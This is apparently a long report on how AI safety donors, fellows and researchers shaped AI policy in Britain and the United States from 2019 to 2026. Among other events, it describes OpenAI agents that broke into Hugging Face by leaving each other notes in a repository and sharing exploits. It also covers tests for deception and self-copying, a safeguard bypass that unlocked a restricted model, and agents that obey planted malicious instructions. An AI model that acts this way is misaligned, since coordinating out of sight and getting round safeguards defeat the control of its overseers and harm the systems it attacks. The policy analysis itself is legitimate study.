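A donor who wants lasting influence can fund people instead of documents. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), this was almost all of the centre's funding at the time.

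CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. Personnel records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy, under a law that lets universities and think tanks lend staff to the government. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

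Matheny now runs RAND, the research organisation that employed many of the Cold War's nuclear strategists. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological risks, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. It also reported that fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit which also received money from Open Philanthropy, were working in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for congressional committees that deal with technology. Jacob Metcalf, a critic who spoke to Hendrix alongside Ahmed, said effective altruist and longtermist groups spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source.

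Fellows have influence mostly through routine work. For a hearing on dangerous AI, for example, a senator's aide suggests the witnesses, writes a memo about what they are likely to say and drafts the senator's questions. The senators will spend the morning on misuse if the aide invites a virologist and a security engineer, but on discrimination if the aide invites a welfare claimant and a lawyer.

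The same aide may then draft the bill. A definition limited to models trained with enormous computing power covers the frontier companies' systems but not the modest program a welfare office uses to look for fraud. In a testing agency, an adviser chooses which abilities to measure and what result should cause concern. Pielke's honest broker would offer several versions of the list, the definition or the test, but a busy office often has time for only one.

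Officials often welcome the help. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a congressional committee who said it "would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do it for them, and an office with that view will also welcome a free expert.

### The argument about donors

Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that staff on loan from outside organisations were shaping federal policy to benefit those organisations' funders. He named Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep restrictions on chip exports.

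Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, which weakens the idea that a donor paid for his White House work. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

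Metcalf's complaint is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He thinks the fellowships crowd out other views of AI. A congressional office has room for only a few fellows, so a group that can pay for one has an advantage over a group that can't. Ahmed makes a similar point about the press in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She describes philanthropists paying for fellows in major newsrooms and worries that some arrive with the AI safety community's assumptions. She also says that work on powerful future AI gets far more money than work on everyday social harms.

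A few donors may be losing their dominance, at least in research funding. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tracks the field's funding, estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 as countries set up their own institutes. But some of the officials who decide how to spend that money may have entered government on donor-funded fellowships, so the donors' early influence could last even as their share of the funding falls.

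Buchanan's career also casts some doubt on the idea that security framing changed what the network wanted. He came from a community known for fearing a danger to everyone, and his best-known achievement as an adviser was a measure against one country. But by his own account, he had always wanted American leadership. The government may have mostly picked advisers who already shared its priorities, rather than changing what its advisers wanted.

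### Briefings and demonstrations

A briefing takes an expert a day and some preparation. In spring 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, who had been testing Anthropic's chatbot for dangerous knowledge, took a box of test tubes to the White House. They held ingredients that could help cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and he had used a chatbot to find out what to get. No one can demonstrate loss of control with physical objects in the same way, which may be one reason why biological misuse became a government concern so early.

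Loss of control became easier to illustrate after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had arranged a session for both parties on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in.

Two days before that session, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted it to cover the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The researchers' most urgent concern might come up under testing, but the other two subjects are about enemies. Schumer was responding to a week of warnings about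 human extinction, so his list suggests that a security frame can change a message when a politician takes it up.

### Resignations

Those warnings had begun on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that the thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

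Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It also makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, a common suspicion when companies call their own products dangerous.

Solender reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Proposals ranged from a mandatory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. The committee Democrat who didn't want staff to spend time on AI was unmoved, and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility.

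Leaders with the power to act were also unmoved. According to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China. Both responded to a warning about human extinction by appealing to the national interest, as Sears's theory would predict.

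Some senators were already working on a bill about catastrophic risks, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had described its purpose in July. So Coxon can't take credit for the bill, but may have made it more urgent.

Local politicians paid Coxon more attention. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he and other former laboratory staff testified on 5 October to the New York City Council, which was considering protection for whistleblowers and a city-run "kill switch". The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* adds that another proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines their companies paid. By then, former employees had obtained a hearing and draft laws included provisions for them, but a city has little power over how a company trains a model.

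Later that month, on 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about three safety researchers it had dismissed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The company said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, while they denied sharing anything confidential with outsiders. The Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. They blamed the company's security incidents on "alignment issues" rather than foreign hackers, a rare example of officials raising loss of control without also citing an enemy. However, the letter was not binding, and its signatories belonged to the minority party.

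The dismissals also test Belfield's other argument, that scarce skills give AI researchers power over their employers. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and Google chose not to renew it. Three people are much easier to replace than 3,000, so the different outcomes may reflect the number of employees involved more than any loss of bargaining power since 2018.

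### From government to the companies

People also move from government to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The project campaigns against such moves, and it counts military contractors and lobbying groups as part of the industry. Many of the people it names worked on defence or homeland security, or at the National Security Council, so the companies are hiring from the audience that the security argument was meant to reach. When New York's council members questioned OpenAI in October, the company's witness was Morgan Dwyer, formerly of the Commerce Department's chip programme.

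*OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that other advisers were leaving the White House around the same time. Each departure leaves the government more dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

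Paul Christiano is one of the few people who connect these institutions. He worked at OpenAI and founded the research centre from which the testing group METR later split off. He also sat on a body that oversees Anthropic until 2024, when he left to design the US government's tests of advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he remained a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department but would stay out of government work involving OpenAI.

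That rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also stops the government from using one of its best experts on one of the companies it most needs to understand. No such rule can remove the earlier incentive for an official who hopes for a job at a company to test its models less rigorously. However, a director who knows what a serious test looks like may improve safety from inside the company.

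Britain had a similar case in the same month. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, resigned as chair of the state research agency ARIA four days after Anthropic announced his new job there. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told a parliamentary committee that officials had known of the plan since 31 July and had thought it enough for Clifford to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The committee's chair said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

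### What insiders think has worked

People in the network have reason to exaggerate their successes to donors, and their failures when they want to rouse supporters. Their critics also have reason to exaggerate the network's influence, since a powerful opponent is more worth writing about. Ahmed called the community's influence on media and policy "extraordinarily effective" in the same year that Frazier found its impact uncertain.

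Christiano's explanation for joining OpenAI's board amounts to a pessimistic assessment of what testing and advice had achieved. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He was justifying a controversial appointment, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. But after two years of running tests for a government mainly interested in national security, he still feared loss of control most.

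Transformer, a news site whose publisher receives money from AI safety donors, has published two criticisms of the movement's strategy. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers escaped the drawbacks of academic life by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults researchers for raising the alarm before they had broad public support. Both criticisms are more believable because they come from a friendly publication.

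In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), researchers who study human behaviour took a more favourable view from outside the network. They wanted to copy the safety community's success, which they credited to tests that produce numbers and practical proposals that fit into existing rules. If they are right, the network did best when it gave officials something they could use without first accepting its view of the future. Such help is easier to provide for dangers that testers can already measure, such as hacking, than for a loss of control that hasn't happened yet.

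## Case report: Britain, 2023 to 2026

Safety researchers have a better claim to have changed the government's work in Britain than in any other country. Within months of the 2023 open letters, the government was hiring people who studied loss of control, and it still employs such people three years later. A history of one country can establish the order of events and who was present, but not what ministers would have done without the researchers.

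### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The chair, appointed in June, was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies building foundation models, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

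The taskforce received its funding before it concentrated on extreme risks. UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* describes its initial focus as public services, and the taskforce's mission included strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, only its safety research moved to the institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the other work stayed in the technology department.

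Safety researchers joined the government while this change was under way. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that he had found one frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April, and Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" the government's investment in AI safety. By September Hogarth had recruited people from DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Redwood Research, a safety research group, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

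National security officials advised the taskforce well before the institute had "security" in its name. They held three of the seven initial seats on its advisory board, and one of them was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two other members were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The remaining two were a doctor and the vice chair, Matt Clifford, who had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First and was also Sunak's joint representative for the coming summit.

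The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The attending governments planned to work towards shared methods of testing models, according to the UK government. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind praised it in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. They had little to fear from the institute, because it was not a regulator and had no power over whether a company released a model.

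### Who put extreme risks on the agenda

The institute's testing plans are the best evidence of the researchers' influence. ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became the testing group METR, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without help, when it became one of the taskforce's first partners. Two months later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed autonomous replication and the deception of human operators among the abilities to test. Officials without such advisers would have been unlikely to choose those tests, even if they worried about AI in general.

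Sunak's reasons for wanting a summit and an institute are much less clear. He had other aims, such as making Britain a world leader in AI safety, and ministers argued that safer AI would spread faster through the economy. The companies' leaders were voicing some of the same fears as the researchers, and they controlled access to the models. A record of Sunak's discussions in the spring of 2023 might show which of these influenced him, but the progress reports can't, because they start after he had made the main decisions.

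### What the new name changed

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and the two statements could both be true only if it had already been doing little on bias.

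The frame certainly changed. In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", and officials defined AI safety broadly enough to cover accidents and social harms. Kyle now spoke of protecting citizens and allies from people who would use AI against them. This replaced risk logic with threat logic. The announcement omitted loss of control, which can happen without anyone hostile being involved.

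It reappeared ten days later. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He also said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

The table compares what ministers and officials said the institute would cover with some of the work it did.

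| Risk | Scope in 2023 | Work before the renaming | Scope in February 2025 | Work after the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Tests published in May 2024 | Included | Tests in the December 2025 report |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Tests published in May 2024 | Included | Tests in the December 2025 report |
| Loss of control | Included | Tests of autonomous systems published in May 2024 | Absent from the announcement, present in Kyle's letter | Tests of abilities linked to autonomy, research on models that cheat, a warning to the prime minister |
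| Bias | Included | Not among the May 2024 test areas | Excluded | Left to other programmes |
| Effects on society | Included | A research director, but not among the May 2024 test areas | Not named as a focus | Research on the use of chatbots for emotional support |

The May 2024 results came from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, which covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, safeguards and autonomous systems. The institute had appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead work on societal impacts, but its first headline results were already about the risks that Kyle would later emphasise.

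After the renaming, the institute's main public product was the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The technology department (DSIT)'s summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%, and that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work they couldn't do before. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that the institute found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model spontaneously behaved harmfully.

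Staff and money are harder to compare. The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 30 by May. In 2023 ministers promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until 2030 if the need continued. The institute still had a far larger budget than its American counterpart in 2026, so it wasn't short of money after its change of name. But the total budget doesn't show how much the institute spent on each risk. The clearest addition in 2025 was a criminal misuse team, which worked with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

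That team's work shows that the focus on security displaced some social harms but not others. Fraud and child abuse injure ordinary people without threatening the nation's survival, but the institute kept them in its remit because they involve criminals. It dropped bias, which usually has no criminal behind it. This is close to what the theory of threat logic predicts.

Much else changed between 2023 and 2025, which weakens the comparison. Britain and the United States both elected new governments, and models became much better at acting on their own. The institute might have done more work on autonomy under any name. Research on loss of control continued after the renaming, but the record doesn't show whether there would have been more of it otherwise.

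### Critics and defenders

Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, which made the earlier charge about military standards, interpreted the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Hogarth had already said in the government's announcement that the AI Security Institute's focus had been on security "from the start".

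Hogarth is right about most of the published tests but not about the founding scope, which gave societal impacts as much prominence as loss of control. The critics mainly lost a commitment to future work on societal impacts. That loss still matters, because the institute can examine models before their release, and a programme that funds solutions to bias is a poor substitute for that access.

The security label may have protected the technical work. Jess Whittlestone, a policy adviser at a British think tank, points out that political interest in AI safety fell sharply between Bletchley and the Paris summit of early 2025, where Vice President Vance said he wasn't there to discuss it. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, she argues that government testing of AI can also appeal to officials who care about innovation or national security. Kyle renamed the institute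 days after Paris, which is consistent with the label having protected its work, but nobody has shown that he would have cut the institute if he hadn't renamed it.

### The campaign in Parliament

While the institute advised ministers, the non-profit ControlAI briefed backbenchers. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 to lawmakers in person. Of those briefed, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

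ControlAI asked each lawmaker to sign a statement that mentioned the risk of extinction, said that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and called for binding regulation. Staff in Parliament warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. The count comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by volunteers who work with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. The volunteers also calculate that about half the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

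The campaign shows that lawmakers will sign a warning about extinction, but it doesn't show which part of the statement persuaded them, because everyone was presented with extinction and security together. Of its organisers, García Martínez describes the result as spreading knowledge about extinction risk, while Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. García Martínez also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development with making lawmakers more receptive.

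The security argument can also become a case for investing in AI. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords leading the campaign, told the journalist Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". A minister could easily deliver the investment without the guardrails.

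Backbenchers also have little power over government policy. Using official disclosures, Lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The industry therefore had regular access that ControlAI lacked, though this doesn't prove undue influence, because ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

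In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). This definition frames loss of control as a national security threat without needing a foreign enemy. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

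### A letter to the prime minister

Two months later, Burnham took up the issue of loss of control himself. On 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

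This is unusually direct evidence of expert influence, because Burnham named the institute as a source of his intervention. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet. But a cyberattack that investigators thought was AI-enabled had also just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the letter may have strengthened a decision he had partly made.

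The attack can explain his urgency, but not why he talked about AI systems that improve themselves. That idea came from the institute, the companies or both. If the institute contributed, that would suggest a body with "security" in its name can still warn a prime minister about dangers from AI itself rather than from enemies.

### No binding law yet

By early December 2026 Britain still had no law requiring developers to let the institute test frontier models. The institute relies on voluntary agreements for access. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,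 minister says*.

A Commons committee wants to replace this arrangement with an AI Safety and Security Bill. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee's proposed regulator, separate from the institute, could pause dangerous training and block releases. Some in Parliament also want to address social harms, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI law to deal with threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

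The government is instead using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan promised amendments to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack by an escaped AI system, but its developer would not.

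## Case report: the United States, 2022 to 2026

American officials have far more power over AI companies than British officials do, because the leading developers and chip designers are American. American officials first used this power against China.

### Chips, promises and a binding order, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials argued that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The rule applied to chips that combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions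 with a slower connection, and Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023.

The restrictions came eight weeks before ChatGPT, and no incident or startling new model prompted them. Experts inside the government are a more likely cause, since Benjamin Buchanan, who had come from the think tank CSET, helped design the restrictions. But Sullivan already wanted a lead over China, so the experts may have shaped only how the government pursued it.

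In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make voluntary commitments, and eight more joined in September. The companies promised to test models before release for bias and for the ability to hack, help with biological weapons, or copy themselves. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models.

Biden made some of this compulsory on 30 October. His Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about the training, weight protection and safety test results of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no publicly known model had passed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, which suggests how seriously officials took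 AI-designed pathogens. They also worried about models that could automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, mostly through instructions to federal agencies.

The concern about deception is the best evidence that safety researchers shaped the order. ChatGPT's success can explain why Biden wanted an order, but not why it covered deception. No known model had escaped its developer's control by 2023, so officials can't have taken the idea from an incident. Safety researchers had been testing models for deception and self-copying since before GPT-4's release, and staff at RAND, which had money from a safety-minded donor, helped draft the order. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that this council of presidential science advisers also met Biden in 2023,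 which shows that scientists had access to him but not that they influenced him.

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it published its first results, jointly with its British counterpart, on models' abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development.

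Biden's last major step was NSM-25, a national security memorandum issued in October 2024. It directed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or build other dangerous models. A companion document required security agencies to look for bias in their own high-risk uses of AI. Security officials were thus supposed to work on both loss of control and social harms, which the theory of threat logic predicts they will neglect.

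### A new president and a narrower institute, 2025

Donald Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the companies' duty to report. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, so the election explains it better than any AI model or incident does. Three days after the repeal, he ordered officials to write a plan for keeping American "dominance" in AI.

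In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, but he still gave the centre a security mandate. Its staff were to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to check foreign models for back doors. His examples included neither loss of control nor bias. The British institute had gone through much the same change four months earlier, but the British minister soon mentioned loss of control again in a letter.

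The centre's new interest in rivals affected what it published. In September 2025 its staff reported that agents built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. This is a safety problem that users would want to know about. The comparison also helped an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

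The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not companies. The plan proposed that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, and that researchers with federal funding order synthetic DNA only from firms that screen their customers. It also directed officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk.

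Concern about loss of control remained in one proposal, for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The plan's stated reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Safety researchers had wanted such research for years and may have influenced the proposal, since its drafters included people who knew the field. But military leaders also want reliable weapons, so they would have had reason to fund the research even if they had never heard of AI catastrophe.

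The administration was less strict about chips. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia could previously sell there. So commercial interests can still override a policy that is justified by national security and aimed at a clear adversary.

### Models that can hack, spring 2026

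The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on an order, and that one early draft of it would have made government vetting mandatory.

In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. News Ghana reports that companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Mythos can't be the only reason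 for these agreements, because the administration had promised them the previous July.

The order Trump signed on 2 June is much more clearly a response to a capability. The White House invited companies to share their models, told the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding instructions for defending civilian federal systems, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. So the order imposed duties on federal agencies but none on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money for the clearinghouse.

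Under Trump's order, the attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". A prosecutor needs a person to charge, and it isn't obvious who that would be when agents break in without instructions. This soon became a practical question because of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had not disclosed when Trump signed the order. At a conference in August, OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

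Although Mythos explains the timing, safety researchers may have influenced the form of the response. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's repealed order, and early access for government testers had been the central idea of the 2024 agreements. This fits Kingdon's theory, which predicts that officials adopt an existing solution after a shock. The researchers had helped develop the practice of testing models before release, and the government now applied it to the one danger that had alarmed officials.

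On 5 June Trump replaced Biden's security memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising fast adoption. The new memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but only for the systems that security agencies adopt. The requirement therefore concerns whether soldiers and spies can depend on their tools, and doesn't address whether a company can contain an experimental model. NSPM-11 also directs defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres, which should make model weights harder to steal. Theft is the risk best suited to threat logic according to the theory, and it did get the attention of the intelligence agencies.

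### Security powers used against Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Congress created this power to protect the armed forces from sabotage by adversaries, but the Pentagon used it in a contract dispute with an American supplier. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June. NSPM-11 then gave agencies a more general instruction to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

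Officials seem to have issued the export control directive of 12 June in response to a warning from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, rather than from a safety researcher. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of the government's trusted partners, said it had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, that would give users Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic called the technique simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

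The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely four days later. Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report any malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government was concerned that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse the models. The terms Lutnick described dealt with what users might do, and he did not mention models acting on their own.

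The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the 2026 directive the first major use of export control law directly against AI models. Biden's Commerce Department had written a rule in January 2025 to license exports of the most advanced model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department scrapped it that May, just before companies had to comply. That rule would have set out in advance which models needed a licence. The 2026 directive applied to two named models from one company, and nobody else could tell from it what would trigger the same treatment.

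OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to, without issuing a directive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their influence over the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

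In June 2026, it became clear that US officials could take a frontier model off the market within a day under existing law. This was mixed news for researchers who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. Officials could act without publishing a standard or their evidence, and the company with the clearest grievance had tried to restrict military uses of its own models.

### A test that few people can read

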